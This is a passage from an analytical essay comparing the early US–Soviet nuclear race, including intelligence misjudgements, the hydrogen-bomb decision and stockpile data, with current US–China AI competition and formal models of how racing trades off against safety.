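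Zaidi and Dafoe reach much the same conclusion, and think better policymaking in Washington alone would probably not have prevented the acceleration. They list changes that might have: a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, perhaps if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945; fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia; military parity between the two sides; or leaders far more worried about a long arms race. All of these would have required a very different postwar world. They warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so they are more confident about Washington than about Moscow.

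A more limited agreement might have been easier to reach than full international control. Stimson's freeze would have let the Americans keep their few bombs, locked away, and the Soviets keep their laboratories, and nobody would have had to hand over uranium mines to the United Nations. But someone would have had to check compliance, and Stalin was set against letting foreign inspectors into the country. If he had signed and carried on in secret, the Americans would have stopped while he caught up. He would have slowed his programme only if he had believed that the freeze ended the American advantage, and it would not have, because the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb.

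The last item on Zaidi and Dafoe's list is a successful American attack on the Soviet programme. Several generals and commentators favoured preventive war in the late 1940s, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between the Baruch Plan and atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. Such an attack might have delayed the Soviet bomb by years, but it would probably also have started a general war in which Soviet troops occupied much of Europe and millions of Soviets died. Many officials saw no need to consider it, partly because they were still confident that the Soviet Union was far from having a bomb.

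## Did the Soviet test make the United States race again?

Stalin's crash programme was a response to the American bomb. For the race to feed itself, that response also had to raise the American effort above the level it would have reached anyway. American bomb production had already been climbing steeply for two years when Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, even though hardly anyone in Washington had expected a Soviet bomb before 1953. In the next seven months, Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb and received a plan for a huge military build-up. These steps look very much like a response to the test, but the earlier growth suggests that the American effort might have kept rising without it.

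### The date Washington expected

The CIA's first estimate, in October 1946, was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the later revisions, which made the forecast more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. It repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr notes that its analysts gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test.

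They were wrong by almost four years. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, counted from the earliest possible date and told Congress that he had been off by only "a few months". British intelligence came closer, forecasting January 1951. The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that in 1945 most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to need four or five years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

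The CIA had almost no information from inside the Soviet project, so its analysts based their estimates on the supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the Americans and British had bought up most of what they could find elsewhere. The analysts thought this shortage would cancel out any help from spies or captured German scientists. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

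The analysts did have a good clue. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. Shipping papers showed some of it going to a uranium works near Moscow. The analysts calculated that 30 tons of calcium a month was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which is more than Kurchatov's first reactor held.

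In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that this much calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But the reactors would have needed more uranium than the analysts thought the Soviets had, so they trusted the geological evidence over the calcium and concluded that the Soviets had at most a small experimental pile. In their worst case, the Soviets had just achieved their first chain reaction and would match the American pace of 31 months from there to a test, giving them a bomb in January 1950.

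American experience was a very good guide to the Soviet timetable, although Steury blames the analysts for relying on it when the Soviets had spies, the Smyth Report and the certainty that a bomb would work. The United States took 31 months from its first pile to its first test. Kurchatov's pile started up on 25 December 1946, and adding 31 months gives late July 1949, about a month before the actual Soviet test. The analysts' mistakes were using the wrong starting date and treating their worst case as unlikely.

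### Why they underestimated this rival

Compton and Urey had made much the same calculation about Germany in 1942, but they planned for the worst case. Part of the difference was the two countries' scientific reputations. American physicists had studied under the Germans and were in awe of Heisenberg, whereas York says almost everyone saw the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

The consequences of being wrong also seemed smaller. A German bomb in 1943 might have lost the Allies the war, but in 1947 there was no war, and the United States had the only bombs. The CIA generally thought a Soviet attack on the West unlikely. Steury found that none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The office responsible was much busier with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections.

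Houghton adds that the government broke up Groves's intelligence organisation after the war because American leaders assumed they had years, perhaps decades, to build a new one. Poor intelligence produced reassuring estimates, so leaders felt no urgency to improve it.

Even a direct hint could be reconciled with the comfortable view that a Soviet bomb was not close. A joint estimate from July 1949, published by the National Security Archive, mentions evidence that the Soviets had finished a plant apparently suited to extracting plutonium. Its drafters suggested that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. The Soviets already had enough plutonium for a bomb by then.

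Because of this complacency, fear of a Soviet bomb can explain little of what the Americans built before September 1949.

### How the Americans found out

According to Burr, Stalin's government kept the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear work. Soviet leaders evidently expected the kind of reaction that a self-reinforcing race requires. They did not know that the Americans could detect the test.

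In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of watching for foreign nuclear explosions. Lewis Strauss, a financier who sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". By the spring of 1949, aircraft were routinely carrying filter papers to catch radioactive dust.

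On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter for three hours at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka Peninsula. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, that the filter's radioactivity barely qualified as an alert. The system's 111 earlier alerts had all had natural causes. A second filter from the same plane gave a much higher count. The air force sent up more planes, and within days a laboratory had found isotopes that only fission could have produced.

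That still left the possibility of a reactor accident. Fission produces many radioactive isotopes that decay at different known rates, so chemists could work out the age of the debris from the proportions remaining. The British flew sampling missions north of Scotland, and the US Navy checked rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. The results pointed to a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell around its core, exploded between 27 and 30 August. William Webster, a defence official, worried that some people would refuse to believe such indirect evidence, so a panel of eminent scientists under Vannevar Bush reviewed it and agreed.

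Truman then announced the explosion himself to forestall Soviet boasting, according to the History News Network. The Soviets did not admit to a test and tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947.

American estimates of Soviet nuclear capability now went from too low to too high. In early October air force intelligence thought Soviet bombers could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and fly home. Burr points out that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951.

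### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

Most American proposals for responding to the test were for more of the same, such as more ore, more bombs and more kinds of aircraft to carry them. The radical proposal was for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use the heat of a fission bomb to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release energy. Designers expected to need some tritium, a still heavier and much scarcer form, to start the deuterium burning. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, limited only by what a plane or ship can carry.

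Time's *The Atom* recounts that on 5 October Strauss urged his fellow commissioners to make an all-out effort. They sought advice from their General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, which met on 29 and 30 October.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight members present supported a crash programme to build it. They objected that a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than existing bombs would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that the United States did not need one even if the Soviets built one, because it could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also saw holding back as a chance to set limits on war by example.

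The committee members disagreed about how to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought instruments would probably detect another power's test even without inspectors. This was a reasonable hope, since a flight from Japan had picked up debris from the Soviet test eight weeks earlier.

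The committee argued for restraint but still wanted a larger atomic arsenal. York stresses that the same report called for studies of new plants, recommended more work on battlefield atomic bombs, and supported a test of the "booster", a small fusion reaction that makes a fission bomb more efficient.

The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal (1949), their chairman, sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, in which he and two colleagues advised against the Super. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, and to go ahead if that failed and the military agreed. All five accepted that if both countries pursued the Super it "would intensify in a new way the arms race".

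Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the longest case for the Super. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, he accused its opponents of contradicting themselves. He argued that if the Super could do no more than existing weapons, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was wholly new, it could decide a war. By his figures, one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would equal about 143 atomic bombs. He saw no moral difference between destroying that area with one bomb and with 143.

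This was a good debating point, but it did not answer the committee's strategic argument, because a country that could already destroy its enemy's main cities gained little from doing so with fewer bombs. McMahon's better reply was that a surprise attack with Supers would free the attacker's atomic bombs to hit American air bases, leaving the United States much less to retaliate with.

He also thought that, since the experts had misjudged the date of the Soviet atomic bomb by three years, nobody should dare assume that the Soviets were not working on a Super "with all haste". Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, suggested that a Soviet project might be "well along to completion", though neither man had evidence of one. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany, and the embarrassing intelligence failure revealed in September made this reasoning hard to dispute. The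 Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it.

### Truman's decision and NSC-68

On 31 January 1950 Truman sided with the supporters. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had told the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. His private order was narrower than the headlines suggested. In *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he directed Lilienthal to find out whether such a weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace to the commission and the Defense Department. Truman had publicly committed the country to a weapon that nobody knew how to build. Seven months later, Los Alamos' *Status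 of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still left open whether any hydrogen bomb would work or be worth the cost.

The same day, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. His directive told the secretaries of state and defence to take into account that Moscow could probably make atomic bombs and might be able to make a hydrogen bomb. The resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68*, which reprints the directive, was mainly the work of Paul Nitze, a State Department planner. It reached Truman in April and called for a massive political, economic and military build-up (introduction to Nitze 1950). *NSC 68* warned that if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first, they would put far more pressure on the West or might attack. The case for hurrying was partly about gaining an advantage, since the Americans could put more pressure on the Soviets if they got the bomb first.

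### What the stockpile figures show

The American numbers below are official counts from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). The Soviet numbers are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament group. These estimates may be too high for the early years, given how few usable bombs Burr thinks the Soviets had in 1951.

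| Year | American warheads | Total American yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,879.99 | 200 |

The American stockpile grew thirteenfold in the two years to 1949 but only about two and a half fold in the next two. The net increase was 120 warheads in 1949, 129 in 1950 and 139 in 1951, so the Soviet test produced no sudden jump. In 1952 the increase was 403, some of which could be a delayed effect of the test, because new plants take years to build.

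But the military had asked for new plants before the test. In July 1949, *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)* described a coming proposal for a "sharp acceleration" of bomb production, with about $300 million of new construction and a target date of January 1956. Truman wanted advice on whether the country needed the expansion and how such a visible increase would affect the international situation. He approved it in October, after the Soviet test had made it very hard to refuse and may have decided the matter. The New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States* reports that General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in a speech that month that the test had come early but that American defence plans were "well under way".

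This earlier growth was at least partly a response to the Soviet Union. York lists the events that had alarmed Americans by then, including the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade, both in 1948. The Americans were building bombs to counter the Soviet army and Soviet policy, and would have had reason to do so even if Kurchatov had failed.

### Korea and the money

Truman did not fund the build-up proposed in NSC-68 when he received it. After North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, American defence spending more than tripled in three years. Hewlett and Duncan connect the war with new production goals for bomb material and with the choice of sites for two more complexes, at Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. Without the war, NSC-68 might have remained unfunded.

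The Soviet bomb may have helped cause the Korean War. Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to approve the invasion, and quotes the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov's judgement that Stalin was "more confident of the Communist bloc's strength". The Communists' recent victory in the Chinese civil war also contributed to that confidence. The Soviet test plausibly increased American spending by helping to bring about the war, but the war depended on decisions in Pyongyang and Beijing as well as Moscow, and the test was only one influence on those decisions.

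### Britain builds its own

The American monopoly had already led an ally, Britain, to seek its own bomb. In 1946 Congress passed an atomic energy act, sponsored by McMahon, that ended most of the wartime sharing of nuclear information with Britain. In January 1947, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided that Britain would build one. They worried about Soviet power, but they also doubted that Britain could count on American protection and thought a great power should not depend on another country for such a weapon.

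Britain built its bomb because it had been shut out of the American programme, since it did not fear an American attack. The British programme also did not speed up the Americans. By CNDP's count, Britain had one warhead in 1953 and ten in 1955.

### The reaction that did feed back

The hydrogen bomb programme comes closest to showing that the Soviet test made the United States race again. American scientists had been studying the weapon since 1942, but York says the work had never had high priority. By McMahon's account, the commission had earlier aimed for a Super in about 1958, and the Soviet test was a "compelling reason" to build it much sooner. Strauss told Truman that the whole debate had started with a memorandum Strauss wrote because of the test. He was claiming some credit for himself, but the dates support his account.

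The American decision in turn spurred the Soviet Union. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) says that the Soviet Union began its hydrogen-bomb programme after the American one. That is roughly true of the high-priority effort, since Stalin signed his decrees within about four weeks of Truman's announcement, but not of the research, which Soviet physicists had been doing for years. Andrei Sakharov had proposed the design that they tested in August 1953 as early as 1948.

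The Americans set off their first large fusion explosion on 1 November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons. The number of American warheads roughly doubled between 1953 and 1955, but their total yield rose almost fortyfold as hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile. Neither country needed the other to give it the idea of a hydrogen bomb, but each gave the other a reason to hurry. Without the Soviet test, the Super would probably have stayed a low-priority project until some other crisis, perhaps Korea, made it urgent.

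## Could fear of a rival's AI be mistaken in the same way?

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* to warn people who work on AI. He worried that able, well-meaning people would convince themselves that a dangerous rival, most likely China, was about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work at least as well as people can. They would then call for a national effort to get there first. If the rival turned out not to be racing, they would have rushed to build a dangerous technology before anyone knew how to make it safe.

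### Belfield's two sprints

Belfield takes a sprint to be a project whose budget reaches about 0.4 per cent of national output in its peak year, as the Manhattan Project's did. His first case is the atomic bomb. Szilard kept the idea of a chain reaction secret for years, then pressed for an American bomb because he believed Hitler might get one first. After the war he opposed nuclear weapons. But Germany had no serious bomb programme during the war, and neither did Japan or the Soviet Union. Belfield thinks the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade.

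The second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the idea by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join the pension scheme because he didn't expect to live to collect it. By a new estimate in 1961, the Soviets had four missiles and the Americans about forty. The Americans kept building and had over 1,000 by 1965, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Belfield thinks the scare led to large missile forces about five years earlier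 than they would otherwise have been built.

He draws three lessons. People should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they join a sprint, and he suggests looking for evidence in AI chips, government budgets and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. They should be wary of secrecy, which kept Rotblat from explaining his resignation and kept the 1961 missile estimate from the public. Experts should remember that governments need them, since he doubts that either American sprint could have happened without scientists who argued for it and then did the work.

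### Does the German record bear him out?

Belfield is right that the Allies were racing Germany to a bomb when Germany was not racing them, but he oversimplifies the story. In his account, Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942 because it would take three or four years, labour and materials were short, and Heisenberg could not guarantee that an explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. The first two reasons fit the record. The third comes from memoirs that Speer published decades later, and it isn't needed to explain the outcome.

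Germany did not give up the bomb in a single decision. The army lost interest, and at a meeting in June the scientists did not ask Speer for a bomb programme. An Allied spy looking for an order from Hitler to abandon the bomb would probably have found only a small research project that nobody had expanded. Anyone checking whether a rival is racing should expect similar evidence, which is much harder to recognise than a decision.

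Belfield also overstates the scientists' influence. Einstein's letter led only to modest research, and the large sums came after the MAUD report. A ten-year delay is possible but a high estimate, because Washington had reasons to want a bomb whatever Germany was doing. His suggestion that a delay past Stalin's death in March 1953 might have mattered a great deal is more convincing.

### Objections to the argument

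Two cases chosen because they were mistakes can't show how common such mistakes are. A historian would have to list every occasion on which a government feared a rival's new weapon and count how often the fear was justified. Belfield accepts this. He has said he wanted to give readers a cautionary tale to remember, not to measure whether governments more often sprint by mistake or fail to sprint by mistake. His essay adds other examples, including the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s and the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which the Soviets ran partly because they assumed the Americans were cheating on a treaty. These examples make the mistake look less unusual, but he also chose them because they were mistakes.

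Governments also underestimate their rivals. The CIA's most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was almost four years too late. Emery-Xu and colleagues add the case of Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Dwight Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme. After the launch he rushed it. Complacency did not prevent a race in either case, but it meant that the Americans started theirs after a shock, when fear was at its height.

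The hardest objection for Belfield is that it can be right to race even when the rival turns out not to be racing. He largely concedes this. He and Ruhl wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that American scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. But then it is not obvious why people should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they start to sprint themselves. Groves's rule required very little confidence. In the invented example used earlier, a project that cost 2 units was worthwhile whenever the chance of a German bomb was above 2 per cent.

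The two positions are compatible if AI differs from the bomb in one respect. Suppose that an AI sprint has the same cost and benefit as in that example, but that cutting corners on safety adds an expected loss of 58 units from accidents. The sprint now makes sense only if

$$100p > 2 + 58$$

which means that $p$, the chance that the rival gets there first, must be above 60 per cent. Somebody who thinks a hurried AGI would be nearly as dangerous as a hostile one should demand the confidence that Belfield asks for, while somebody who thinks accidents unlikely can reasonably race on a hunch. Much of the argument about whether China is racing is therefore really an argument about how dangerous it would be to hurry.

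### Manhattan Projects for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, proposed the kind of race Belfield worried about. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give parts of the AI industry a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of others at American suppliers. Bush's committee had wanted much the same priority for its plants in December 1942.

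The Commission did not claim in its recommendation that China has an AGI programme. The National Academy of Sciences also made its case for an American bomb in November 1941 without citing a German one. Both argued for hurrying because of the advantage the technology would give whoever had it. The Commission did doubt how well the United States could see into China. In its tenth recommendation, it called for a classified study of whether intelligence agencies could still spot signs that China was preparing for war, given the country's growing secrecy. It listed signs such as oil stocks and factories switching to military production, but did not ask for a similar study of Chinese AI.

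The Commission has since given more attention to the inputs to AI. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on China's use of data and on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to finished models. In August 2026 its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to a Reuters story reported by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

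President Donald Trump's government has invoked the Manhattan Project for something less like a race to AGI. His November 2025 order created the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's laboratories to apply AI to science, and compared its urgency and ambition to the wartime project's. On AI in general, officials more often talk about the space race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples, including a White House plan titled "Winning the Race". It also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems not doing what people want.

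By Belfield's spending measure, Americans are already sprinting. When he wrote, he put 0.4 per cent of American output at about $84 billion a year. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, nearly eight times as much. The comparison is loose, because much of that money buys ordinary computing capacity that the companies expect to rent out at a profit. Still, a government programme prompted by fear of China would now add to a very large commercial effort, whereas in 1942 almost nobody would have built a uranium plant without the government.

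### What is China trying to do?

Several specialists think that China's leaders are not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a tool, not to achieve AGI. The Wire China has reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the leadership had never made it a national target. They hoped that using AI across the economy would help China move away from growth based on cheap exports. According to Brookings, most of the industry has the same priorities and concentrates on making models efficient and getting people and factories to use them.

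But DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important Chinese developers, do talk about building AGI. According to American Affairs, the Chinese state also pays for much of what an AGI programme would need, including data centres and vouchers for computing time. Its aim is to spread the use of AI, but the same data centres could train more powerful models. China's emphasis on robots isn't clearly reassuring either, since some researchers think machines that learn by acting in the physical world are a promising route to AGI.

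A shortage of chips may explain part of China's restraint. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the country's focus on other goals to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies plan to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026. If China cannot win a contest of computing power, it has good reason to say that it is running a different race. German officials also gave up on a bomb partly because they thought they could not finish one in time, and such a judgement can change if the means become available.

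The evidence seems strong enough to say that China had no publicly known crash programme for AGI in the first half of 2026. It is much weaker on what Chinese leaders want privately, and on what they have concluded since then, as AI has kept improving quickly. News that Germany had decided in 1942 against building a bomb would have stayed reassuring for years, because Germany had no reactors, no enrichment plants and hardly any heavy water. China already has laboratories that build advanced models, which its leaders could redirect in months if they changed their minds.

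### How far behind are Chinese models?

Nobody in Washington could examine a German reactor in 1942, but anyone with enough computing power can examine the best-known Chinese AI models. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used benchmark scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI put open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

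These figures measure the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies sell access to. They are a good guide to the gap between China and the United States only because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Raschka's figure also leaves out models that companies have finished but not released.

The gap also doesn't measure how well each side would do alone. Some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. The American company Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Arbel and Tokson. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint congressional report concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way.

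If the congressional report is right, the narrow gap makes China look like a more formidable rival than it is, because copying helps a follower keep up but not take the lead. At a conference at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scientists from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the Americans within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. One of them thought even that might be too optimistic.

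Compton and Urey feared a serious German competitor that did not exist, a mistake nobody could make about China today. But Americans could still mistake a capable commercial industry for a state crash programme, or a close follower for a country about to pull ahead. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026) also warns against treating the contest as a single race. It puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents, and China ahead in AI for robots and other physical machines.

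### What can outsiders see?

Bush's search for German power stations big enough to supply a bomb plant was inconclusive, but the same method should work better on AI. The largest American data centres now need around a gigawatt, as much as a big power station produces, and a complex of that size in China would be hard to hide from satellites. Analysts can also count chips, since very few companies make the most advanced ones. They can follow research papers and the careers of leading scientists too.

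None of these methods is fully reliable. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the site ChinaTechNews, alleges that $10 billion worth of restricted chips from the American company Nvidia have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told Congress that the company broke no trade laws. If the allegation is even partly true, estimates based on legal sales are too low. Satellite pictures of a data centre can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a secret model.

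The Bulletin article adds that a government can exaggerate its software more easily than its tanks. It quotes the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warned that other countries might spend heavily to match an achievement that was never real. Khrushchev's missiles had roughly that effect. Published weights are a partial safeguard, because nobody can fake the performance of a model that anyone can test. They set a minimum for estimates of Chinese ability but no maximum, which is what somebody afraid of a secret programme would want to know.

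Intentions are the hardest thing to observe, and conversation is one of the few ways to learn them. In July 2026 the US-China Commission sent its first delegation to China in seven years, and Kuiken complained that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted. Guancha quotes Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, who explained that Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in American policy. Chinese executives who spoke frankly to it would run a risk for little gain. Bethe and Weisskopf had a similar problem in 1942, when they realised that questioning Heisenberg would give away the Allied project.

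### Would knowing more make the race safer?

Belfield assumes that accurate information calms people down. Accurate information about Germany's bomb program would have done so, but two mathematical models of technology races suggest that it does not always have this effect.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$, then chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

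Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. When $e$ is 1, a team considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster. The paper compares the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own, across three situations that differ in what the teams know.

Take two bitter rivals, with $n = 2$, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$. Suppose first that neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

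$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

Here $s$ comes to 1, and there is no risk at all. Neither team has enough reason to gamble.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, $x$, but not its rival's. The equilibrium becomes

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

which in this example is $x/2$. A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, while a weak one has to take risks to have a chance. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the probability of disaster is one third.

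Finally, suppose that both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below $s - \Delta$, so overtaking is worth slightly less than $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, up to a maximum of 1. Since $e$ is 1 here, the leader's safety level equals the size of its lead, up to that maximum.

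Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and neither knows the other's, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25 per cent. If they learn each other's capabilities, the leader finds that it is only 0.3 ahead and cuts its safety level to 0.3, so the risk rises to 70 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability is only 0.4, the leader learns that it is 1.1 ahead and takes every precaution, and the risk falls from 25 per cent to zero. Over all possible pairs, the increases outweigh the decreases, and the average risk when capabilities are public is five twelfths, or 42 per cent.

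The result depends on the assumptions. The second row of this table assumes less enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, which makes cutting corners matter more than skill.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest situation in both rows, but no government can choose it. AI companies now know quite well what they can do, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Which of those two is safer differs between the rows.

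Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states race with scores $k_i$ and $k_j$, and the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

In this formula $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and does not stand for enmity. The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 per cent of the time if $m$ is 1, about 86 per cent if it is 6, and almost always if it is 20. When $m$ is low, luck matters so much that neither side gains much by cutting corners.

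In the newer model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and decisiveness also determines whether information helps. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging up to 1.44, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness, $m$, is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. As in the older model, states that learn they are far apart in capability relax, while states that learn they are close compete harder. The relaxing effect is stronger when a small lead does not guarantee victory.

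The paper uses the missile gap, when the Americans hurried because they wrongly thought they were behind, to illustrate the danger of secrecy between unequal rivals. It uses Sputnik to illustrate the danger of openness between close rivals. These examples fit the paper's model only loosely, because the disasters in the model are accidents during development, whereas the main danger of building a thousand missiles was nuclear war.

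Neither model covers the German case properly, because both assume that every team is in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the option of staying out, which most states have chosen with nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent in the models is a rival so far behind that it poses no threat, and in that case good information always helps. Belfield's advice to find out whether a race exists is therefore sound when there might not be one. China is a close competitor on the published benchmarks, and for close competitors the effect of more information depends on how decisive the race is.

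People who doubt that the AI race is decisive have good arguments. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber. When the United States built one, its enemies still had slightly less stealthy aircraft, whereas a country without an atomic bomb had nothing nearly as good. He thinks a country two years behind in AI would similarly have slightly worse AI. Arbel and Tokson add that AI knowledge leaks so easily that when the leader speeds up, its followers tend to speed up too.

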